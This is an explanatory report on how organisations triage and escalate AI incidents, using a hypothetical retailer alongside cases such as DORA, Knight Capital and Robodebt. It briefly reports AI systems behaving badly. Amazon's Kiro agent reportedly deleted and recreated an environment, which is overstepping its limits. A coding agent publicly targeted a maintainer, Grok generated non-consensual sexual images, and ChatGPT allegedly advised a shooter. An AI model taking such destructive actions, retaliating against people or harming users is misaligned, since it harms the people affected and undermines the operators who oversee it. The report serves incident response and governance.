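Finance offers a usable model. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers computer failures at financial firms, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets its thresholds for a major incident. They include more than 10% of a service's clients or more than 100,000 clients affected, a duration of over 24 hours, an impact in two or more member states, and costs above €100,000. An incident normally counts as major if it affects a critical service and meets two of the thresholds. Firms that don't know how many clients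 were affected have to estimate the number.

DORA doesn't apply to a retailer, but the refund fault would have met two of its thresholds. The fault lasted more than a day and drew repeated complaints from different clients, which count as damage to reputation. The scale below uses the same approach with smaller, invented numbers. An incident's level is the highest one for which it meets at least one condition.

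| Level | People affected | Cost so far and expected | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | Fewer than 10 | Under £1,000 | None |
| 2, moderate | 10 to 99 | £1,000 to £9,999 | Two reports of the same fault in a week |
| 3, serious | 100 to 9,999 | £10,000 to £99,999 | One customer sees another's personal data; the fault continues a day after the first report |
| 4, critical | 10,000 or more | £100,000 or more | Injury or a credible threat to life; a sexual image of a child; nobody can stop the system |

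The false promises cost £1,200 a day, so they start at Level 2. If engineers need two weeks to fix the problem and the owner leaves refund answers on until then, the expected cost is £16,800 and the incident should be raised to Level 3 immediately. The assessor can give a near miss the level it would have reached and label it as a near miss. A blocked reply containing another customer's address would then be a Level 3 near miss, and engineers would look at it even though the filter worked.

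### Amazon's outages and the question of cause

People can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether an AI system contributed. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an interruption to a tool that customers use to track their spending. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. The newspaper's sources said that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

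In a public rebuttal, Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" and said the same problem could have occurred with any tool or manual action. It added that the interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made the same error but pointed out that an AI agent made this one.

A similar argument followed in March 2026, after Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times had seen two versions of an internal document about the outages. The earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, but the later one did not. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools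 and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still calls the cause "unrelated to AI", on the grounds that its systems had let a user's error spread too far. It also says that the newspaper corrected some of its first claims.

The accounts disagree about how many incidents involved AI, but they agree on the central facts. In Amazon's own account of the March incident, an AI tool gave bad advice and a person followed it. By that account, "user error" and "AI contributed" are both true, but an assessor filling in a form that allows only one cause has to leave one out. A company that sells the tool, as Amazon does, has a reason to leave out the AI. A person has nearly always granted the permission or trusted the answer, so if human error ruled out an AI incident,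 the register would contain almost no incidents.

The retailer's form should therefore ask only whether an AI system's output or action was one of the steps that led to the harm, and how sure the assessor is. The root cause can go in a separate field. Without a record of the AI system's involvement, nobody can later check whether a similar incident has happened before.

A count of such entries does not prove that AI tools cause outages. If engineers use AI for 80% of their changes, about 80% of faulty changes will involve AI even if it adds no risk. To find out whether AI adds risk, the organisation has to compare outages per change with and without it.

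### Ten incidents and eight criteria

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested whether a set of triage rules would catch real incidents. They wrote eight criteria, drawing on AI law and on rules from fields such as public health, finance and aviation, and applied them to ten documented incidents. The framework is designed for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, which is a far higher bar than a company needs for its own triage.

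| Criterion | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Was AI a causal factor, and how confident is the assessor? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this field, for example military use? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or did the developer lose control? |
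| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach Level 4 or 5 of 5? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require several countries to cooperate? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that others share? |

An incident is escalated at once if it meets criterion 3, whether or not anyone has been harmed, or if it causes severe harm that spreads across borders. A revealing near miss leads to an alert, in which countries share information or offer help. The assessor discards an incident if AI played no causal role, if it is out of scope, or if it meets none of the later criteria.

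Gomez and colleagues started from 27 possible questions and left some out. They dropped the one about the intent of the people involved because assessors can rarely establish intent during triage and don't need it to decide whether to escalate. A retailer can likewise wait until the fault has stopped before working out who is to blame.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked state group used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
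| Users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Users of several companies' chatbots suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network of over 280 websites planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
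| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI did not alert police to an account later tied to a school shooting | Discard |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as the espionage, and less well for harm that builds up from many small events. An incident needs Level 4 to pass the severity test, but neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm scored above 3 in any one category. This was because the scale didn't describe distress, dependence or lost dignity well. Gomez and colleagues say both cases passed once assessors considered the events together, but they don't explain how a 3 became a 4. The assessors seem to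 have judged that harm this extensive had to count as severe.

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently, and ten incidents can't represent every kind of risk. All ten were already known, so the exercise can't be used to estimate how many incidents go unnoticed. The paper's criticisms of EU and Californian law come from reading those laws alongside the cases, not from a record of incidents that regulators missed.

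The paper's most useful finding for a company is that a trigger depends on definitions, and both depend on data. The retailer's trigger of "100 people affected" works only if staff agree on whether a customer who never noticed the false promise counts as affected, and if the logs let them count such customers. Unless both conditions hold, lowering the trigger to 50 won't help.

### Four designs that miss incidents

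Waiting for confirmed harm doesn't work when the person who sees the danger can't see its result. A developer may notice that its model has helped someone with a biological weapon but will probably never learn what that person did next. Gomez and colleagues recommend escalating without proof of harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and the outcome. Public health already works this way, since countries must notify the World Health Organization of a single case of smallpox. The retailer's equivalent is the credible threat to life at Level 4.

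Thresholds can also be too vague to test or too high. EU law refers to "serious harm to a person's health", but a developer has no way to measure when harm to a user becomes serious. California's law uses exact numbers, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but a breach affecting 10,000 people could fall below all of them. DORA's thresholds fall between these two, and a firm can check most of them from its own records.

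Judging events one at a time hides harm that comes from their number. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok to undress people in photographs. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reports an analysis by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day in January. The other five leading sites for such images averaged 79 an hour. Gomez and colleagues credit this count to the research group AI Forensics. They estimate that a single image might score 2 or 3 for severity, while the whole pattern reaches 4 or 5.

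OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written summary of press coverage, reports about 3 million images over 12 days, of which 23,000 probably depicted minors. An assessor using the retailer's scale could have assigned Level 4 on the basis of any one of those 23,000, or about 1 image in 130, without knowing the total. Gomez and colleagues recommend raising the severity rating when the people affected are children or otherwise vulnerable, which existing scales don't do.

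The Grok case also shows why assessors need to ask "Is it continuing?" again after each fix, rather than close the case when the fix is announced. X restricted image generation to paying subscribers after 9 January. AI Forensics sampled Grok's images and found that the share showing people in minimal attire fell from about half around New Year to below 10% by mid-January. But in early February, Reuters found that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people without their consent, according to OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026).

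The last weak design treats continuing harm as a discrete event. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show signs of problems such as psychosis or mania. Because such harm has no start date or end, a rule that escalates whenever harm is present would be triggered constantly, and a rule that requires a distinct event would never be triggered.

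### Grouping events with one cause

If the retailer applied its scale to each false promise separately, every £120 case would stay at Level 1, far below the £10,000 threshold for Level 3. But at ten promises a day, the combined cost passes £10,000 on the ninth day and reaches £72,000 after 60 days (600 promises × £120).

Under DORA, financial firms must treat smaller incidents as one major incident if they occur at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria for a major incident. Firms must check for such groups every month. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity measures and significant incidents for relevant entities* (2024) defines recurring incidents the same way under the EU's general cybersecurity law, so the approach isn't limited to financial firms.

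A monthly check is too slow for the retailer, which could spend up to £36,000 on false promises between checks. A weekly check would limit that to £8,400. The retailer also has to base its total on the estimated number of promises, not just the reported ones. If it counts only the two a day that support workers report, the total doesn't pass £10,000 until day 42.

The word "apparent" in the EU rule matters because nobody knows the root cause yet during triage. The assessor can group cases by what went wrong and which version of the assistant was running, then split or merge the groups as engineers learn more. A reasonable test is whether one fix would probably stop all the cases in a group. If the retailer uses a group as broad as "the assistant gets things wrong", it will have one permanent incident that everyone ignores. Separate groups for shoes, coats and hats would again leave it with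 small cases that never reach a threshold.

### Tolerances for harm that doesn't stop

Some faults will continue at a low level however well the system works. For these faults, Gomez and colleagues borrow the idea of a tolerance from finance. Payment firms expect to lose some money to fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set level. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority requires banks and insurers to set "impact tolerances" for their important services, meaning the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable.

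To apply this to AI, Gomez and colleagues propose that companies first agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously, and then set limits. A limit could be a sudden rise above the baseline, a sustained increase over several weeks, or a fixed ceiling for one kind of harm. Companies now use different categories and publish only occasional snapshots, so nobody can compare their results, and each company in effect chooses its own baseline.

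Suppose the retailer's assistant gives a wrong delivery date in 100 conversations a day, with little harm to customers. The retailer could fix what it can and escalate only if the daily average over a week rises above 120. It can choose this limit the same way it would choose the alarm level on a complaint chart.

A limit based on change misses problems that were there from the start. If 85% of MiDAS's fraud findings had been wrong every week from its launch, an alarm for increases would not have gone off in two years. A tolerance therefore also needs a fixed ceiling, which someone other than the system's owner should agree to. Individual cases can still be unacceptable when the overall rate is within tolerance. For example, a user who talks about suicide needs help immediately.

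### Tumbler Ridge and the threshold for acting on a warning

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's head of global policy, O'Leary (2026), said that an automated system detected the account in June 2025, and that human reviewers considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned it but did not refer it, because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". According to Mother Jones (2026), OpenAI has confirmed that staff debated whether to notify the police before leaders decided that the case fell short of the threshold. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler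 Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the company contacted the police only after the shooting. OpenAI then discovered that the shooter had opened a second account, which its system for spotting banned users had missed.

Other claims are still allegations. NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) describes lawsuits in which families say that the safety team urged managers to call the police and that ChatGPT's design reinforced the shooter's violent thoughts. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that British Columbia has also sued, arguing that one phone call could have prevented the attack. Nobody can know that from the public record, because it depends on what the police would have found and done. The province's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s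 chat history*).

In about April 2026, Gomez and colleagues discarded the case because, on the established facts, ChatGPT was a possible source of warning. In November, Follman (2026) reported in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* that the chatbot had given the shooter advice, and Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* describes a lawsuit that makes a similar claim. If a court accepts these accounts, the answer to "Did an AI system contribute?" may change. An organisation should be able to reopen a case when new evidence arrives.

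Answering "no" to that question must not close a case in which someone's life may be at risk. A customer could threaten to hurt somebody in a message to the retailer's assistant. If the assistant responded properly, that isn't an AI incident, but a person still needs to see the message quickly. The form should therefore send every credible threat to a trained reviewer before anyone asks about causes.

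OpenAI's threshold required a threat to be credible and imminent. The attack was still eight months away in June 2025, so reviewers may have applied the rule correctly and still missed the danger. O'Leary says the company has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may not mention the target, means and timing of planned violence. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June account to the police.

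Lowering the threshold would solve only part of the problem. The public account describes few options between banning the user and calling the police. Banning a dangerous person's account stops them from using it, but also stops the company from monitoring them through it. One intermediate step could be to get a quick second opinion from someone outside the company. The Canadian internet law clinic CIPPIC reports that the government and OpenAI discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations.

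Organisations also need to review old cases whenever they change a threshold. Otherwise, the new threshold protects people only from threats that the organisation discovers later. Canada's AI minister said that OpenAI would review previously flagged accounts under its new criteria, but the company did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

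### What low thresholds cost

Organisations receive too many signals to escalate them all, even when a missed warning makes that tempting. If OpenAI had staff spend ten minutes reading one conversation from each of the 500,000 people who show signs of serious mental health problems in a week, it would take about 83,000 hours. That would require about 2,100 people working full time every week.

Reports to the police can also hurt innocent people. If ten of a service's 100 million users were planning an attack, a rule might catch nine of them and wrongly flag only 1 in every 100,000 of the others. The police would then receive nine reports about real plans and about 1,000 about novelists, angry teenagers and people with frightening thoughts they would never act on. Officers would visit some of these people because of a private conversation, and would have less time to investigate the nine real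 plans.

Even a report that stays inside the company affects privacy, because a person has to read the conversation. People who expect this, including some who have nobody else to talk to, may stop confiding in chatbots. Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted by NPR, worries that overly strict rules would make chatbots less useful to those who need them. Tim Marple, who used to work on detecting threats at OpenAI, told NPR that he favours mandatory reporting because he doesn't trust the company to decide. Both concerns are reasonable, and an independent reviewer with a narrow remit would partly address both.

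The right threshold for acting on a signal depends on the action. Suppose it costs the retailer £100 in staff time to investigate a suspected fault, and finding a real one ten days sooner saves £12,000. Investigating is worthwhile whenever the chance that the fault is real exceeds 100 ÷ 12,000, or 1 in 120, so the retailer should investigate many signals that turn out to be false alarms. It can't do the same calculation for a call to the police, because people's lives and liberty are at stake, and a mistaken call harms someone other than the person it might protect. A trained reviewer can look at every apparent threat within the hour, but should have a specific reason to believe the threat is real before giving anyone's name to the police.

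## Getting an incident to executives and the board

An assessor can judge an incident correctly and still fail to get anyone to act on it. In the invented chain of 1,000 incidents, this last step lost 81 of the 270 that assessors had judged correctly. An escalation path sets out in advance who owns the risk, who has authority to intervene, and how to isolate the system or shut it down. *The AI incident response plan most organisations still don’t have* (Norton, 2026) lists these as the three things an organisation must know immediately when an AI system goes wrong. Norton is a security chief and vice chair of the board of ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security staff.

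### The retailer's path

The path below uses the retailer's four severity levels. The owner is the head of customer service, and her deputy is the support manager.

| Level and main triggers | Who is told | Must respond within | Who may switch off | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one confirmed fault | Owner | The same day | Owner or deputy | Deputy |
| 2: 10 people, £1,000, or two reports of the same fault in a week | Owner and on-call engineer | 4 hours | Also the duty manager | Deputy, then operations director |
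| 3: 100 people, £10,000, one customer's data shown to another, or a fault continuing a day after the first report | Operations director, head of legal, head of internal audit; the board the same day | 1 hour | Also the operations director and on-call engineer | Chief executive |
| 4: 10,000 people, £100,000, injury, a threat to life, or a system nobody can stop | Chief executive and chair of the board's audit committee; the board within 3 hours | 15 minutes | Anyone on duty | Finance director; another audit committee member |

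The assessor enters the number of people affected, the cost and the time of the first report, and the case-tracking software works out the level and sends the messages. A message counts as delivered only when somebody accepts it. If nobody does in time, the software contacts the stand-in. This fallback matters most at weekends and in August, when the person named on the escalation path may be away.

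The triggers should be automatic because people hesitate to pass on bad news, and a report can stop at each person in the chain. If a support worker's report has to go through four managers, and each passes on 90% of what they receive, only 66% of reports will arrive (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If each manager also takes a day to think about it, the assistant will make another 40 false promises in the meantime. Managers may have good reasons for waiting, such as wanting to be sure of the cause, but an executive can deal with an uncertain report if it is labelled as uncertain.

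Automation can't correct a false entry. An assessor who would rather not disturb the operations director can record 95 customers instead of 105. The one-day trigger for Level 3 is harder to avoid, because it depends only on how long the fault has been running.

### Who may switch it off

More people should be allowed to stop the system than are required to. The on-call engineer may be the only person awake who understands the fault, and she shouldn't have to find a director before acting. The retailer also has to promise that nobody will suffer for a shutdown that turns out to be unnecessary, or people won't use the permission.

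Stopping the system can cost more than leaving the fault running. If staff take over the 1,000 refund conversations a day at £3 each, that costs £3,000 a day, while the false promises cost £1,200. These two figures alone don't justify leaving the fault running, because nobody knows on the first morning that the true cost is £1,200, and misleading customers may be unlawful whatever it costs. Engineers can also stop the fault more cheaply by restoring the version from before the update, or by holding back any reply that announces a refund without an approval number. The duty manager needs to know about these options, and how to use each one, before an incident happens.

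At the higher levels, it helps to make shutdown the default. At Level 3, the retailer could have refund answers switch off after an hour unless the operations director has recorded a reason to keep them on. That way, the fault doesn't continue just because a busy executive hasn't responded.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital, a US share-trading firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a fault that its computers had reported by email before trading opened. Its software followed fixed instructions and was not AI in the modern sense, but the case is useful because the warning named the fault and went to the firm's staff.

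*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US markets regulator, the SEC, describes what happened at Knight. The firm had written new code for the system that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked his work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so certain orders would activate Power Peg on that server. Power Peg no longer kept track of how many shares it had traded, so it would keep sending orders indefinitely.

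At about 8:01 a.m., pre-market orders began to trigger automated emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight's system sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they came in. Nobody acted on them, or used them to diagnose the fault once trading had begun.

In the next 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. The firm had no procedures for responding to such an incident, so engineers tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. They made things worse when they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused Power Peg to start up on those too.

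Senior staff at Knight Capital could see the unwanted shares piling up in one of the firm's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't display it, and exceeding it triggered nothing. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* also explains that Knight had not connected its risk monitoring to order entry, so exceeding its capital thresholds did not stop orders. The losses brought Knight close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

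The emails might not have saved the firm even if someone had read them. "Power Peg disabled" doesn't sound like a threat to a company's survival, and a reader would have needed to know what Power Peg was. The SEC calls the emails only a potential opportunity to find and fix the problem. Still, Knight had 89 minutes to ask an engineer about them. Sending a message to a group also lets each member assume someone else has dealt with it, which is why the retailer's path names one person and requires a reply.

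Knight lost about $10 million for each minute of faulty trading. The retailer's one-hour limit for Level 3 would have been useless there, and even 15 minutes would have cost around $150 million. The time allowed for a human response has to depend on how fast the harm can grow. The refund fault costs about £50 an hour, so an hour's delay does little damage. If the assistant could pay refunds itself and made 1,000 wrong payments of £120 in an hour, the retailer would lose £120,000 before anyone had to respond. For such a system, the payment software should cap the total paid out per hour and alert someone when the cap is reached. The law firm WilmerHale drew a similar lesson in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, which says trading firms need controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

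### Robodebt and the second route

Executives at Knight didn't know about the emails. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, warnings reached senior officials repeatedly over several years, but the scheme continued. Like MiDAS in Michigan, Robodebt automated a simple calculation rather than using modern AI. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who had earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits while unemployed appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while on benefits. The government then demanded repayment unless the person could prove they hadn't earned that money while on benefits.

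The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The inquiry traced what happened to each warning. In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that the proposed averaging did not fit social security law. Officials removed this, the main problem, from the proposal that went to ministers in early 2015. The ministers approved a document that did not mention averaging and stated that the scheme needed no new legislation.

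The next warnings came from Terry Carney, a law professor who heard benefit appeals at a tribunal. He ruled in five cases in 2017 that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, did not appeal. An appeal would have gone to a higher level of the tribunal, which publishes its decisions, while rulings at Carney's level stayed unpublished. The department accepted the five rulings but kept using the same method on everyone else.

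In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, sent the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and the department left it as a draft. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General had advised that it was unlawful. That was 32 months after Carney's first ruling and almost five years after lawyers first gave advice. By then, as a Federal Court judge found in 2021, the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

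The warnings went to officials in the departments that had designed and run the scheme and had promised the government large savings from it. Those officials could decide whether a warning went further, so faster warnings would not have helped much. When an escalation path ends with the system's owner, warnings can stop there even if everyone involved is honest, because the owner has already argued that the system works.

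The retailer therefore needs a second route around the owner. Staff can already take a concern to the head of internal audit. The case-tracking software should also send him, without anyone's consent, every Level 3 and Level 4 case, every case whose severity the owner has lowered, and every legal opinion or court ruling about an AI system, including drafts. He reports to the chair of the board's audit committee and can phone her directly. The head of internal audit should also hear about any customer's claim that the owner settles before a judge can rule on it, since the same fault may affect people who didn't sue.

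A bypass can also do damage. People will soon stop confiding in an auditor who takes every disagreement to the board, and he may know less about the assistant than its owner does. A reasonable rule is that he tells the owner when he escalates a case and includes her reply, but doesn't need her agreement.

### What organisations say about their own paths

Three organisations published surveys relevant to escalation in 2026. All three sell services related to AI governance, such as training, certification or consulting, so they benefit when companies feel unprepared. Nobody checked the respondents' answers in any of the surveys.

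ISACA (2026) asked more than 3,400 professionals in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident. The poll found that 56% did not know, 32% believed they could do so within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer. Among the 681 European respondents, 59% did not know and 21% thought they could do it within half an hour, according to ISACA's *Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system* (2026).

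These figures measure what people know, not how long a shutdown takes. A privacy lawyer may not know how to stop a chatbot that an engineer could switch off in a minute. The question was also about security incidents, and a wrong refund promise may not be one. But in ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39% did not know whether their organisation even had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system. Only 12% said that it had one and tested it regularly, according to ISACA's commentary on the poll. A support worker on a Sunday shift is unlikely to know whether a shutdown procedure exists if IT auditors and security staff don't.

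Respondents also disagreed about who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm. In the worldwide poll, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer and 13% the chief security officer, while 20% did not know. Only 38% were confident that their board understood AI risks and was acting to address them.

BSI, the British standards body, says in *Human by Design* (2026) that its wider research found that 75% of organisations had an AI failure in the past year and 38% have an AI governance programme. BSI also polled 1,287 business leaders in nine markets and seven sectors for *Human by Design*, but doesn't say whether the 75% comes from that poll or what counted as a failure.

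It is less clear how many organisations have a formal process for handling AI incidents. Mills (2026) puts the figure at 47% in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, citing BSI. However, BSI (2026) used 47% for the share with "formal AI governance processes", which can exist without any procedure for incidents, so Mills may have misread it. In 2025, 29% of organisations told BSI that they had processes for managing AI incidents in a timely way, and about a third had a process for logging concerns or inaccuracies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *BSI Warns of Looming AI Governance Crisis*. Without a reliable figure for 2026, it is unclear how much this has improved.

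IBM's results look much more reassuring. In *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (IBM, 2026), 80% of executives said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or most senior executives in the past year. IBM counted agent failures, exposed data, wrong AI-driven decisions and AI security breaches as incidents. According to Nordqvist's *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (2026), the polling firm Censuswide surveyed 3,221 executives in September at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

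The wording "board or C-suite" makes 80% easier to reach than it sounds, because an incident would count even if only the chief technology officer heard about it and no board member did. The respondents were also senior managers, and any incident known to a respondent in the C-suite had by definition reached the C-suite.

Even if the 80% is accurate, most incidents could still be failing to reach executives, who can count only the ones that somebody recognised and passed on. Suppose every company has eight AI incidents a year, and each has a 19% chance of reaching an executive, as in the invented chain. The chance that at least one reaches an executive is 1 − 0.81^8, or about 81%. About four in five companies would then answer yes to IBM's question, even though roughly four in five of their incidents never reached an executive. The other companies would answer no, despite having just as many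 incidents.

A company can tell its chief executive about a failure without knowing how to halt the next one, which is how 80% of executives can report an escalated incident while most of ISACA's respondents can't say how quickly they could stop a system. Among organisations that had escalated an incident to senior leadership, 40% changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. Nordqvist points out that the others may have fixed the software or retrained staff instead, so the share that took action may be higher than 40%.

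IBM found another gap between formal and practical responsibility. Almost all the executives (98%) said their organisation had assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But when IBM asked who was responsible for bad outcomes from AI agents, only 17% gave the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer. To manage agents that act without approval at each step, 32% expected that by 2027 they would need defined thresholds for escalation to a human.

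### What the board needs at once

Directors can't debug an assistant, and they meet perhaps once every month or two. When an incident is serious, they need to know who is affected, whether the harm has stopped, what management doesn't know yet, and whether they have to decide anything. The notice below assumes the refund fault lasted six weeks, until an accountant asked about goodwill payments. The 420 promises and expected cost of £50,400 make it a Level 3 incident.

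> To all directors, from the chief executive. Monday 16 November, 4 p.m. Since 5 October, our customer assistant has been telling some customers that a refund is coming when nobody has approved one. We have found 420 of these promises, worth about £50,400, and there could be more because our search may have missed unusual wordings. We switched off refund answers at 11:20 this morning, and staff are now answering those questions. We suspect the update of 5 October but have not confirmed the cause. An accountant found the problem, not our monitoring, and we don't yet know whether support staff had noticed it earlier. We have already paid 168 of the customers. I have decided to honour the other 252 promises, and we will write to those customers by Friday. The head of legal will tell me by noon tomorrow whether we have to notify anyone outside the company. The head of internal audit will look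 into why we took 42 days to notice, and will report to the chair of the audit committee. You don't need to decide anything today. I will write again on Wednesday at 4 p.m.

The notice went out before anyone had confirmed the cause. A later notice could have given a complete explanation, but the directors might have learned of the problem from a newspaper first. A chief executive will most want to cut the sentence about the accountant, which is probably the most useful one to the board. A £50,400 loss is manageable, but six weeks without detection suggests that there could be other undetected faults.

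### The regular report, and how to avoid flooding the board

Smaller incidents belong in a regular report, which can fit on a page. Here is one for the retailer's board, with invented figures.

| Measure | Last quarter | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 9, 3, 0, 0 | 22, 5, 1, 0 |
| Time to detect at Level 2 and above: median and longest | 6 days; 11 days | 3 days; 42 days |
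| Found by monitoring, staff, customers, others | 2, 4, 5, 1 | 12, 11, 4, 1 |
| Overdue actions, and the oldest | 1; 12 days late | 3; 70 days late |
| AI systems in use, and those without monitoring | 11; 5 | 14; 5 |

Incidents rose from 12 to 28, probably because the company has become better at finding faults, although the increase looks alarming on its own. Monitoring and staff found 23 of the 28, compared with half of the 12 the quarter before. Better detection also lowered the median time to detect. The longest time needs its own figure, because the refund fault would not show up in the median.

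The last two rows deserve more of the directors' time than the incident count. An action 70 days overdue means the organisation knows about a weakness and has not fixed it. Five systems have no monitoring, so the board can learn nothing from their lack of reported incidents. A director could reasonably ask what those five systems do, who decided not to monitor them and when that will change.

A board can also receive too much information. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), a survey of 2,000 technology leaders, reports an average of 54 AI-agent incidents a year, 17% of them high-severity. If the board received a separate notice about each one, it would get more than one a week, and directors would soon start to ignore them, as nurses do with a sepsis alarm that is usually false. Limiting notices to the high-severity incidents would reduce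 them to about nine a year, which a board can read properly. Some managers also have a reason to send too much, because a warning deep in long board papers lets them say later that they told the directors.

Too little escalation is still the worse mistake in most organisations, because a missing notice can leave a fault running for months, while an unnecessary one takes ten directors a few minutes each. The board can adjust the thresholds as it learns. If it gets more than about one notice a month and rarely has anything to ask, the thresholds are probably too low. If it gets none for a year from a company with 14 AI systems, it should ask internal audit to check whether the escalation path works.

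### Directors' legal duty to have a reporting system

Under US law, directors can be personally liable if they make no attempt to have such information reach them. The most important cases come from Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company.

In *Caremark* (1996), Delaware's Court of Chancery said that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate information and reporting system. The state's Supreme Court confirmed in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that directors can breach this duty by utterly failing to set up any reporting system or controls, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it, for example by ignoring clear warnings. In either case, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job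 and were not merely careless. The *Caremark* court called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

For years courts dismissed nearly all such claims at an early stage. One exception was *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety, and no rule requiring managers to report safety problems to directors. Managers had received test results showing contamination, but the board's minutes did not mention them. Blue Bell argued that it had manuals, inspections and managers who briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because none of these was a system for telling the board about food safety, which it called "mission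 critical" for a company that makes only ice cream.

A company can monitor its products extensively and still, in the legal sense, have no reporting system if nothing requires the results to reach directors. The Court of Chancery applied this principle to Boeing in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people. Flight-control software that relied on a single sensor had pushed the planes' noses down. Shareholders alleged that the board had no system for reporting on safety, because no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and directors got information about it only when managers chose to supply it. They also alleged that the board ignored the warning from the first crash and treated it mainly as a public relations problem. The court let both claims proceed.

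The judges in the Blue Bell and Boeing cases were deciding whether the claims could proceed, so they assumed the shareholders' allegations were true. Both cases then settled, for $60 million and $237.5 million, without a trial to establish what the directors had known.

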